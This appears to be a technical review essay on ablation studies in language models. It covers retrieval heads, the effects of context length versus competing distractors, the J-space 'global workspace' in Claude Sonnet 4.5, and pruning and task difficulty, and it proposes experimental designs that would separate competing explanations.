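The heads that do the copying change from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which heads were copying at each token of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. Of the heads that copied at either of two neighbouring tokens, only about 28% copied at both.

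If a researcher ablates the 20 heads with the highest average scores, the effective ablation strength varies within a single answer, because the number of active heads among those 20 changes from token to token. Based on the overlap that Lin and colleagues report, the 20 would include roughly 9 of the 13 active heads at a typical token, but more at some tokens and fewer at others.

To avoid this, they ran the model twice for every token, once to find the active heads and once to ablate them. This ruined retrieval at nearly every length and depth they tested, while ablating an equal number of top-ranked or random heads ruined it only at some. They also varied the number of ablated heads, but only at a length of 5,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as they increased the number of ablated heads to 20. Some of the usual top 20 heads acted as backups, copying at tokens where they had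 been inactive before the ablation, but this did not make up for the loss.

The needle in this test was a long random code, and one wrong character counted as a complete failure. Part of the steep fall may therefore come from small errors at each token, as in the serial-error model.

### What happens at different lengths?

In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) looked for retrieval heads in four models, using texts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens and five needle positions. Bayram then ablated all the retrieval heads in two of the models and tested those models at 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but reported only the average over the three lengths.

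In OLMo-2-7B, the average score across lengths fell from 100% to zero, so the model scored zero at every length. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average fell from 100% to 58%, which could mean 58% at every length, or 100%, 74% and 0% as the text grew. Ablating random heads had no effect in either model.

Bayram compared two separate context lengths only for a weaker ablation. These models use a method called RoPE, which marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the vectors that heads compare. Some pairs rotate quickly, while others rotate slowly enough to distinguish distant positions. The ablation zeroed the 16 slowest-rotating of each head's 128 numbers in 30 retrieval heads of Qwen2.5-7B.

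*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer texts in models that read both text and pictures. It identified the top 5% of heads separately at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. On average, 71% of the heads for finding text were the same at both lengths. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it then ablated the heads found at one length and tested the model at the other length.

The table shows the accuracy left after each ablation when the needle is text.

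| Study and model | What was ablated | Text length in tokens | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayram, OLMo-2-7B | All 87 retrieval heads | 1,024–4,096 (average) | 0% |
| Bayram, Qwen2.5-7B | All 58 retrieval heads | 1,024–4,096 (average) | 58% |
| Bayram, Qwen2.5-7B | Part of 30 heads | 4,096 | 28% |
| Bayram, Qwen2.5-7B | The same part of the same heads | 8,192 | 22% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 58 heads found at 128,000 tokens | 8,000–35,000 | 0% |
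| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 58 heads found at 8,000 tokens | 100,000–131,000 | 9% |

Bayram interprets the drop from 28% to 22% as a sign that the model depends more on these numbers in longer texts. The evidence is weak because three runs at 4,096 tokens ranged from 28% to 34%.

Li and colleagues' ablation destroyed nearly all retrieval even in the shorter texts, so the damage could hardly increase with length. But their results don't rule out that a few heads are a reserve for long texts, because the heads common to both lists may have caused most of the damage in both tests. A better test would ablate only the heads that appear on the long-text list but not the short-text one, about 17 of the 58, and measure accuracy at both lengths.

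### Are retrieval heads a reserve for long texts?

Models also use retrieval heads on prompts far shorter than any of these. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) ablated the retrieval heads of several models and collected their replies to ordinary requests averaging about 64 tokens. One request was for an introduction to the company Chengdu Push Biotechnology. With its retrieval heads ablated, the model shortened the company's name to "Chengdu" and left out part of its address. A model with other heads ablated got both right.

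They also ablated increasing numbers of retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Scores were noticeably lower with 30 to 50 heads ablated and below 10% with more than 60 ablated. The problems are short, but a model also has to look back at the steps it has written.

The evidence therefore favours the view that retrieval heads perform a necessary computation rather than act as a standby reserve, at least for tasks that require copying from the text. Wu and colleagues found that ablating them had little effect when a model answered general knowledge questions directly. Qwen2.5-7B's 58% is the main exception. The ablation may have missed some of that model's retrieval heads, since a second method of finding them agreed with the first on only 22% of the heads.

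This computation also tolerates some damage. At a length of 4,096 tokens, Bayram set the slowest-rotating values to zero in different proportions of the retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points when 30% of the retrieval heads were affected, but by 58.5 points at 50% and 97.5 points at 100%. Zeroing more values per head had a similar effect. In 30 heads of OLMo-2-7B, accuracy was 98.5% with 8 values zeroed per head, 88.5% with 16 and 17.5% with 32. Zeroing 32 random values instead left accuracy at 98%.

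A necessary part with slack could be a shared pool, in which case its slack should shrink as the load rises. No one has tested this by measuring dose curves at several context lengths. Li and colleagues did test three doses on questions about real documents of 128,000 tokens. The undamaged model scored 48%, and ablating 1%, 5% and 10% of its heads lowered the score to 23%, 10% and 3%. Losing 1% of the heads halved the score, so the model had much less slack here than Qwen2.5-14B had at 4,096 tokens. But the model, task and kind of ablation also differed, so length may not be the reason. At the highest dose, the model also got stuck repeating itself in 28% of its answers, a sign of more general damage.

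### Length or competition?

A longer text usually also contains more sentences that resemble the one the model needs. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of similar sentences in undamaged models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a needle, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by one of two kinds of filler. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler was sentences of the same form as the needle, giving codes for the river or for other things.

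Qwen2.5-1.5B still found the code 96–99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but only 11–21% of the time with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of competing filler.

Nearly all the harm came from sentences that gave a different code for the river. At a fixed length of 2,048 tokens, one such sentence cut the probability of the right code to about 25% of its value without filler, two cut it to 11%, and six or more cut it to 3%. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens with no such sentences, the models were right at least 97% of the time. Liu could not test this in longer texts, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one such sentence.

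Some of this harm comes from ambiguity in the question, not from the model's retrieval. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7310, nothing in the text shows which is right. Even a perfect reader could give the right code a probability of only 50% with one conflicting code and 33% with two. On the logarithmic scale Liu uses, this ambiguity accounts for about half of the loss.

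*UNREAL* (2026) supports the conclusion with a different kind of competitor. The passage containing the answer was always present. Adding passages that a search had retrieved as relevant lowered a model's score more than adding the same number of random passages, and the gap widened with more passages.

Adding length can lower accuracy, though. On MMLU questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59% to 36%, while neutral text of the same length lowered it only to 57.5%.

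### Why hiding the filler is a poor control

Another way to isolate length is to hide the filler from the model's attention while still counting it in the position numbers. The needle might then be 20,000 positions before the question with nothing visible in between. Du and colleagues found that models still did worse under these conditions and concluded that length alone hurts performance.

Liu repeated the procedure and compared it with visible filler. At 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, although the same filler had barely lowered it when visible. The likely reason is that such gaps never occur in training, so hiding the filler makes the input unnatural. The effect was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

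In an ablation experiment, hidden filler would be a second kind of damage that increases with length. If ablating retrieval heads did more harm at 32,000 hidden tokens than at 2,000, the extra harm might come from combining the two kinds of damage.

### How competitors could imitate an effect of length

Liu also measured how much attention the needle received from the eight heads that attended to it most in a short text. Across all trials, this attention explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2–8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss was almost zero until the needle's share of attention fell to about 0.35, and rose steeply below that.

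If this threshold is real, an ablation could seem to do more harm because a text is long when the cause is competition for attention. Suppose the needle gets a 0.70 share of attention in a text with few competitors and 0.45 in a text with many. The undamaged model finds the answer in both. An ablation that removes 30% of this attention lowers the shares to 0.49 and 0.32, and the model fails only in the second text. If the second text is also longer, a researcher might attribute the failure to its length. Liu did not alter the attention directly, so the evidence for the threshold is only correlational so far.

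Such a mistake is less likely in Bayram's experiments, where the filler came from old books that contain few sentences resembling a passphrase. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the filler was a mixture of web text and pictures, and the undamaged model found a picture among other pictures only 55% of the time. Ablating 58 random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads lowered this to 23%, so a large part of the harm on this task was not specific to retrieval heads.

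### A grid that would separate them

To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs to vary the dose, the context length and the number of competitors independently, as in the following example design.

| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Retrieval heads ablated | 0, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100% |
| Text length | 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens |
| Competitors | 0, 4, 16 and 64 |

The competitors could be earlier codes for the same river. The question would be about the latest code, so there would always be a single right answer. Even 64 of these sentences fit into 2,000 tokens, and visible neutral text would fill the rest. As in any dose-load grid, the researcher would also ablate random heads and check whether the same ablation disturbs the model more in longer texts.

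If the number of competing sentences is the load, the critical dose should fall as that number rises from 4 to 64 and stay the same as the text grows from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. If length is the load, the critical dose should fall as the text grows and stay the same as competing sentences are added. A fall in either case would be evidence that the heads have spare capacity that the load uses up, as in a shared pool, though it could also happen because competing sentences draw the heads' attention away. If the critical dose stays constant in both cases, neither kind of load draws on the heads' capacity.

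This works only if the undamaged model does well in every cell. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of counting in long texts, the two models were right only 13–29% of the time before any ablation when they answered without writing out their reasoning. In that condition, ablating selected heads did not consistently do more harm than ablating random heads from the same layers, perhaps because accuracy was already so low.

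The distance between the needle and the question must also stay fixed, because different heads may work at different distances. *Distance-KV* (2026) describes a way to save memory by learning which distances each head needs to cover. In three models, 62–78% of heads kept only some of the distances. Forcing each head to keep either all distances or none lowered the average score at 128,000 tokens from 63.7 to 44.5. A researcher could keep the needle 1,500 tokens before the question in the main grid, then move it further back in the 32,000-token texts to measure the effect of distance separately.

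## Does ablating a model's internal workspace spare easy tasks and ruin hard ones?

Most of the ablations so far switch off components, such as heads or layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests the effect of deleting some of the content that passes through the components while leaving them running. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", a model must first work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's researchers found such unspoken words in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, it answered "6".

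They compare these unspoken words to the contents of a global workspace. In global workspace theory, from neuroscience, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing, and a small shared store makes a few contents available to all of them. If a model has such a store with limited capacity, ablating the store should do little harm on easy tasks and a lot on hard ones.

### One direction for each word

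The researchers find the unspoken words with a method called the Jacobian lens. For an internal state at a given layer and token, they calculate how a very small change would alter the model's final state at that token and every later one. Including later tokens lets the lens find words the model might say eventually, not only the next word.

The effect of a change depends on the text. Suppose the same change raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in one text and by 0.2 in another, but lowers it by 0.3 in a third. The lens uses the average, which is 0.1. Averaging cancels effects that are peculiar to one context and keeps the general tendency. The researchers averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, which gave them a matrix for each layer:

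J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

The output layer has a vector *u* for each token in the vocabulary, and it gives a token a high score when the final state points along *u*. Combining the two gives a direction at the earlier layer:

v = Jᵀu

On average, a small change along *v* raises that token's score more than a change of the same size in any other direction. The J-space is the set of states formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

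The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-space directions together can cover the whole stream rather than a separate part of it. Deleting all of them would delete everything in the stream, so a researcher has to choose which to remove.

### Removing the ten most active directions

At each token, the researchers removed the ten most active directions, except any that corresponded to the unablated model's ten most likely next words. Removing those could stop the model from outputting an answer it had already computed. Because the ablation removes each chosen direction completely, they varied its strength by changing the range of layers it covered, with light, medium and heavy settings.

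Without ablation, Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly. Ablation lowered its accuracy significantly, and heavy ablation brought it close to zero. The same ablation had much less effect on most of the model's next-word predictions in ordinary text. The exceptions tended to require an inference about the context that the model had to make without writing it out, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. There, the ablated model still wrote fluently, but its guesses were generic.

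The researchers then applied all three doses to fourteen tasks.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even at the heavy dose | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU), odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar |
| Scores well below those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller undamaged model | Decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia, two-hop questions, translation, writing sonnets |
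| Much less harm with written steps than without | GSM8K mathematics problems, answered both ways |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this ablation as deleting the J-space entirely. That overstates how much is removed, because the full study found about 25 directions active at a typical token, and the ablation removes at most ten. Performance on the tasks in the first row may therefore have held up either because those tasks don't use the J-space or because enough of it was left.

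### Are the spared tasks easier, or just different?

In each of the five spared tasks, the prompt contains the answer or the model chooses from a few fixed options. In most of the harmed tasks, the model has to produce words it hasn't been given. The number of steps a task takes does not explain which tasks survived. Trivia scores fell sharply, although a trivia question usually takes a single lookup, while scores on MMLU, which contains many harder questions, hardly changed.

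The ablation's exception for likely next words may add to the difference. On a multiple-choice question, the undamaged model's most likely next words would normally include the option letters, so the ablation doesn't remove them. On the spider question, it keeps the answer, "8", but can remove the unspoken step, "spider". The same setting can therefore amount to a weaker ablation on a task with no unspoken step.

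Another ablation in the study avoids this problem because it removes heads and needs no exception for particular words. The researchers switched off the 1% of heads best suited to copying J-space content from one token to another. The model's most likely next word changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off the same number of random heads from the same layers. In a separate test, they planted a concept in the model's activity and asked it what it had noticed. Switching off the copying heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it. Routine prediction was again affected less than a task that depends on the J-space, but reporting a planted concept is a different kind of task, not a harder version of next-word prediction.

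The three doses don't form a clean scale either, because removing J-space directions has different effects at different depths. The researchers wrote prompts that hint at something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one, and kept the 63 prompts on which the undamaged model did both correctly. Removing the "France" direction at 38–54% of the model's depth hardly affected its ability to name France, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often. Removing the direction at 75–92% of the depth made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Extending an ablation from the first band into the second would therefore add a different kind of damage.

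The researchers compared the medium dose with the removal of random directions on ordinary text and the two-hop questions. A full comparison would also cover the light and heavy doses, and the random removals would change the model's internal state by as much as the actual ablation does. In other experiments, ablating later layers or more than ten directions tended to make the model's writing incoherent, so some of the harm at the heavy dose could be general damage, although the five spared tasks limit how much of the harm this could explain.

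### One text, three questions

A cleaner comparison keeps the text the same and changes only what the model has to do with it. The researchers used eleven short passages with line breaks at a regular width. To continue such a passage, the model has to track how many characters are in each line. They also asked it to state that number, or to give only the number's first letter.

When the model simply continued the text, number words were almost entirely absent from the J-space. They appeared when it had to state the count, and at more positions when it had to give the first letter of the count. The researchers replaced every number in the forties with one in the sixties. In one passage, the stated count changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the line breaks stayed where they were.

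This shows what the undamaged model does, so it is better evidence than the fourteen tasks are that the J-space is idle during some easy work. It also fits the idea that the J-space is a reserve that stays idle until a task needs it. However, stating a number is not obviously harder than breaking a line at the right place. The model may use the J-space when a task needs information in a form that the model can put into words, regardless of the load.

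### Writing out the steps

The GSM8K results come closest to varying the internal load within a single task. Here is an invented problem of the same type: "A box holds 6 pens. Ann buys 4 boxes, gives away 9 pens and shares the rest equally among 3 friends. How many does each friend get?" A model that must answer immediately has to work out 24 and 15 without writing them down. A model that can write its steps can write "6 × 4 = 24" and read the 24 back later. Both do the same arithmetic, but the second model has fewer intermediate results to hold internally.

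*Verbalizable Representations* reports that ablation did substantially less harm when Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its steps. The number of damaged tokens can't explain the difference, because the ablation acts on every written token and the longer answer has more of them.

The exception for likely next words could explain part of it. Just before the model writes "24", that number is probably among its ten most likely next words, so the ablation leaves it in place. When the model answers immediately, it never writes 24, so the ablation can remove the number. The ablation may therefore remove less from the written version at the points where the intermediate results matter.

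Starting accuracy also affects the comparison, because the study reports scores as shares of the undamaged model's score, and the same fall in log-odds is a larger share of a low score than of a high one. A model usually starts lower when it can't write out its steps. The study also tests only two levels of load, written and unwritten, so we can't tell from its results whether the harm grows steadily with each unwritten step or appears suddenly.

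### How much does the J-space hold?

The figure of 25 comes from rebuilding the model's internal state by adding J-space directions one at a time. After about 25, another J-space direction improved the match no more than a random direction would. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

These 25 directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and counted how many were among the lens's top 25 words at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared at any time across all the workspace layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer. The number stayed flat as the list grew because older words dropped out. When all 80 words belonged to one category,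 nearly all of them appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The J-space seemed to represent the category rather than the individual items.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues point out that 25 directions is far more than the three or four items people can typically hold in working memory. They suggest that many of the directions are facets of a single object or scene, so the real capacity is smaller.

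The count also depends on the method. Wang and Reid (2026) counted list words in three other models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Counting words that ranked highly in the lens gave 0.7 words for Qwen3.6-27B, 1.8 for Huginn-0125 and 2.4 for Ouro-2.6B. Counting words that helped to rebuild the internal state gave 2.0, 3.6 and 4.9. Both methods gave a lower count for the model with 27 billion parameters than for the two with about 3 billion, which would be strange if the counts measured memory. Wang and Reid conclude that the counts show how much the lens can read. The lens finds only content that influences the model's output, so it would miss a word that the model holds but isn't using.

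The six words in Sonnet 4.5 also don't show how many it could recall, because the whole list remains in the prompt and attention can retrieve a word from it later. To test whether six is a limit on performance, a researcher would have to give the model a task that requires all the words at once.

### Erasing the contents or reducing the space

Even if the J-space does have a limited capacity, the ablation doesn't test it, because it removes what the J-space is holding rather than reducing how much it can hold. If the J-space were a shared pool with room for 25 items, removing ten places would leave 15, more than enough for a question with one unspoken word. But the ablation ruined exactly such questions, because it removes the ten most active directions, which probably include the one the answer depends on.

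The near-zero score therefore shows that the model needs the contents of the J-space to answer a two-hop question, not that it ran out of room. Another experiment supports this. The researchers measured the model's full internal pattern for an unspoken word and split it into a part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it. Replacing the inside part with that of another word changed the answer to match the new word in 61% of 90 questions. Replacing the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the inside part from changing in response.

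Ablating a fixed number of directions can also remove a larger share of what an easier task needs. Removing ten directions could completely erase the single unspoken word needed for one task, but might erase only two or three of the six words needed for another if each word has four active directions. This would tend to make the easier task look more fragile.

A researcher can also test the workspace's capacity by filling it instead of ablating it, and the study includes a small experiment of this kind. The model copied an unrelated sentence while concentrating on two other things. When these were two themes, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, both appeared in the lens at the same token 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected by chance. When they were a theme and the calculation 3² − 2, both appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance.

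The model largely avoided this conflict by handling the sum and the theme at different tokens. The answer to the sum reached the lens's top five words somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when the model had only the sum to work on, and in 72% when it also had a theme. A calculation and a theme do seem to compete at the same token, but spreading the work across tokens avoids much of the interference, so a limit at each token does not set a fixed limit for the whole task.

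### When the next loop repairs the damage

Wang and Reid tested two sizes of ablation in looped models, which run the same layers several times before answering. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn runs a block of four layers 16 times in these tests. They first removed only the direction for the concept that a prompt asked about. Then they removed the ten directions at each position that together best rebuilt the model's internal state. The table shows how many previously correct answers stayed correct.

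| Model and place of the ablation | One direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, second loop only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Huginn, last few repeats only | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Huginn, a wider range of repeats | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (no loops), middle layers | 72% | 64% |

Removing ten directions that belonged to random words left 87–97% of answers correct in every model, so the harm depended on which directions were removed.

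After the narrow ablation in Ouro's second loop, the third and fourth loops apparently recomputed the missing concept from the prompt. These later loops could replace one missing direction but not ten. Wang and Reid saw this kind of recovery directly when they swapped one concept for another in the second loop only. When the swap failed to change the final answer, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of the second loop but 44th at the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

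A researcher who had tried only the narrow ablation would have concluded that the model doesn't need the J-space in its second loop. The same mistake is possible in ordinary models, because later layers can also restore something an earlier ablation removed.

These results don't show how many directions, between one and ten, must be removed before recovery fails. The directions for the two ablations were also chosen differently, so the ablations differ in more than the number of directions removed. Removing one, two, four and then seven of the same ten directions would show how recovery changes with that number. Wang and Reid also did not grade the prompts by difficulty, so we don't know whether the later loops can repair less damage when a question is hard.

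### Longer gaps and incomplete removal

Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test in which the load varies by degrees. In people, some kinds of learning require awareness only when there is a delay between a signal and the event it predicts. At their suggestion, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed a version for language models, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last and the number of words between them varies. For example, every sequence that begins with "violin" ends with "river". Dehaene and colleagues report preliminary results in which ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

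This is the closest thing to a load curve for the J-space, although the report gives no figures. A standby reserve could explain it, but so could two side effects of the design. Each extra word between the two gives the ablation another position to damage, so the total damage may increase with the gap. And when the words are adjacent, the model may complete the pair more simply, by repeating whatever followed "violin" last time.

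Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed a partial replication to the same collection. He and two colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen3.6-27B and reproduced several of the findings, including some on verbal reports and translation. They did not report a version of the top-ten ablation or the capacity tests. Their poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to a weaker model or mistakes in the replication.

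On two-hop questions, exchanging the final answer worked better than exchanging the unspoken step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the model represented pairs such as France and Paris in closely related ways. If so, the model could reach "Paris" without a separate step through "France", and the question would put less load on the J-space than expected for two hops. Wang and Reid had more success exchanging the unspoken step in the same model, changing the answer in 52% of trials.

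Nanda finds the evidence for a store of intermediate results convincing but warns that the lens locates each concept only approximately, so ablating a concept removes only part of it. For example, in one of the team's own experiments, some Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" became active when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence. Pushing the model's state away from the directions for these tokens made it less likely to recognise puns and wordplay, but ablating those directions had little effect.

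Incomplete removal matters most for the spared tasks. If the heavy ablation leaves behind part of each concept and the directions outside the top ten, classification and extraction may still depend on what remains. In that case, all tasks would use the J-space, not only the hard ones.

### A grid for the J-space

A more decisive experiment would extend the comparison between written and unwritten steps. The prompt for the pen problem could include some of the steps, and the model would have to give the final number immediately.

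| Steps written in the prompt | Steps left to do silently |
|---|---|
| 6 × 4 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15, 15 ÷ 3 = 5 | 0 |
| 6 × 4 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15 | 1 |
| 6 × 4 = 24 | 2 |
| None | 3 |

The researcher would pad the prompts with neutral text to make them equally long. The ablation would cover the same layers every time and remove 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of every active direction, rather than of a fixed ten. It would spare only the final answer at every load. For each dose, the researcher would also remove random directions until the model's internal state had changed as much as it did under the ablation.

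If the J-space is a standby reserve, the model should still solve problems with no silent steps after the J-space is completely removed, whereas it should fail them if the J-space is a shared pool. If the critical dose of ablation is lower when the model has more steps left to do, that would favour a shared pool over a necessary computation with no slack.

The number of silent steps only roughly indicates the load on the J-space. For the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Anthropic's researchers found that replacing 4 or 17 in Sonnet 4.5's J-space had almost no effect, while replacing the intermediate results 21 or 42 changed the answer. The first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Before running the grid, researchers should use the lens to check that each added step puts another intermediate result into the J-space.

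The critical dose could also fall because errors compound over the steps. To separate this from limited capacity, the researcher could compare sums that have the same number of steps but require the model to hold different amounts at once. The sum 6 × 4 − 9 + 2 needs one running total, while (6 × 4) − (3 × 5) requires the model to keep 24 while it works out 15. If the J-space has limited room, the model should fail the second sum at a lower dose. Since the model may store the 24 at an earlier token, the researcher would have to use the lens to confirm that both numbers are active at the same token.

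## What else could make hard tasks suffer more?

An ablation can leave performance on easy prompts intact and severely reduce it on hard ones even if the model has neither a reserve nor a shared pool. This can happen because errors compound over the steps of a task. Hard tasks may also be more sensitive to any damage, backup components may compensate adequately for the ablated part only on easy prompts, or the model may use different components as the load rises.

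### Do hard tasks suffer more from any damage?

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, an early experiment that varied damage and task difficulty together, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) damaged models by pruning, which permanently sets some of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero. They mainly pruned the weights closest to zero. Such weights occur throughout a model, so pruning them spreads the damage more widely than ablating one part. The table lists the six ways they made a task harder.

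| What made the task harder | Levels | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Less training data for the task | 6 | RoBERTa-Base |
| More answer options per MMLU question | 2, 3 and 4 options | Vicuna-7B |
| More text around the answer, then no text at all | 5 | Vicuna-7B |
| Fewer worked examples in the prompt | 5, 3, 1 and 0 examples | Vicuna-7B |
| A larger gap between human and model scores | 3 tasks | Vicuna-13B |
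| Naming a fact instead of choosing an option | 2 tasks | Vicuna-7B |

On all six scales, performance fell more on the harder versions as pruning increased. For example, Vicuna-7B, a chat model, could lose up to 14% of its weights without a drop in its MMLU score when the prompt contained five worked examples. Without the examples, removing that many weights lowered its score.

Yin and colleagues conclude that small weights store knowledge that hard tasks need. Their experiments with RoBERTa, an older language model, show that the small weights contain something useful. When they let the pruned weights grow back during finetuning (further training on one task), the model did not regain its performance. When they instead kept 90% of the weights fixed at their original small values, the model did as well as usual on the simpler tasks. But they always pruned weights by estimated importance and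 never compared this with pruning at random, so the results don't show that hard tasks need these weights in particular.

The design of the RoBERTa experiments could also exaggerate the effect of difficulty. Difficulty meant less finetuning data, and finetuning came after pruning, so the models in the hardest setting had the least opportunity to recover.

The Vicuna models had no training after pruning, but the study reports their losses as percentages of the original score, without correcting for guessing. Suppose damage halves the share of questions a model can answer, from 40% to 20%, and the model guesses the rest. With two options, its score falls from 70% to 60%, a loss of 14%. With four options, it falls from 55% to 40%, a loss of 27%. The loss on the harder version seems nearly twice as large, even though the model lost the same amount of knowledge.

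Quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) lowered scores less consistently than pruning did. Scores almost always fell as pruning increased, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 1, but the correlations for quantization ranged from 0.32 to 0.87. Yin and colleagues conclude that quantization does not separate easy from hard tasks in the way pruning does. However, its correlation rose with difficulty on both tasks they tested. Quantization may have harmed the easy versions so little that chance determined the order of their scores, in which case it also harmed the hard versions more.

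Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues found a similar effect in networks far simpler than language models (*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, 2025). They trained networks with a single hidden layer to tell two handwritten digits apart. The easy pair was 0 and 7, and the hard pair was 7 and 9, which look more alike. They then pruned the smallest weights or added random noise to all the weights, without retraining. Across 100 training runs per task, the networks trained on the hard pair lost accuracy sooner under both kinds of damage.

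Undamaged accuracy was above 98%, so different starting scores can't explain why hard tasks suffered more. A likelier reason is that the right answer beats the wrong one by a smaller margin on hard tasks. Suppose the margin is 3 on an easy image and 1 on a hard one, and damage changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The undamaged network gets both images right, but the damaged one fails on about 0.1% of the easy images and 16% of the hard ones.

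Jankowski and colleagues also tried two cruder kinds of damage on every pair of digits. They replaced each weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign, and separately shuffled the sizes of the weights while keeping their signs. The losses from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.96, so a pair that was fragile under one was nearly always fragile under the other. Both methods preserve the signs, so they are not entirely independent. Each pair also had its own network, so the study doesn't show how damage affects a single network at two levels of load. Still, the results are good evidence that a task can be generally fragile, and an ablation experiment has to rule this out as an explanation.

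### Matching the damage on easy prompts

The usual control is to ablate the same number of random heads, but an invented example shows that this is not enough to establish that the chosen heads matter more for hard prompts. A researcher has picked 30 heads and tests the model on lists of 2 and 10 people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last two rows are alternative outcomes of the same test.

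| Heads removed | 2 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 95 |
| 30 chosen heads | 90 | 40 |
| 30 random heads | 98 | 91 |
| 120 random heads, outcome A | 90 | 41 |
| 120 random heads, outcome B | 90 | 72 |

With 10 people, accuracy falls by 55 points when the chosen heads are removed and by only 4 when 30 random ones are. But removing the chosen heads also does more harm with 2 people, so they may just be more important at every load. The researcher therefore removes more random heads until accuracy with 2 people also drops to 90%, which takes 120 heads in this example. In outcome A, any damage that lowers accuracy by 9 points on the short list ruins it on the long one, and the chosen heads have no special connection with long lists. In outcome B, the chosen heads account for 32 points of the drop on the long list that general damage does not explain.

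The match needs care because, with 200 prompts, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 2.1 points, and a small mismatch on the short list could mean a large one on the long list. Testing several numbers of random heads and interpolating between the results is safer. If the researcher selects random sets because they score 90%, some will have reached that score by luck, so the comparison should use new prompts.

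Random heads should also come from the same layers as the chosen ones. Jankowski and colleagues damaged single layers of DistilBERT, a small language model that labels names in text, and found that damage to the early layers did much more harm than damage to the late ones.

If removing the chosen heads doesn't lower accuracy with 2 people, as expected if they act as a reserve, there is no loss for a random ablation to match. Removing 5 random heads, or even 50, may not lower accuracy either. One solution is to use the largest random ablation that doesn't lower accuracy on the short list. Another is to match the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which can shrink before accuracy falls.

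*Conditional Co-Ablation* used a matched control of this kind to test whether equally harmful ablations bring out the same backups in GPT-2. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, it kept the 16 that best matched the three name-copying heads in harm to the task, change in the model's output, and depth. Ablating these sets on new prompts did not bring out the same backups. Matching only the number of heads would have given a much weaker control, because removing the name-copying heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.28, while removing three random heads raised it by 0.15 on average.

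### Can backups make a necessary part look like a reserve?

After an ablation, later components may change what they write and restore part of what was lost, which researchers call self-repair. As *Conditional Co-Ablation* recounts, McGrath and colleagues described this in 2023 as the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to layer normalization, which enlarges whatever an ablation leaves in place, and some to components that normally erase part of an attention head's output and erase less once the head is gone.

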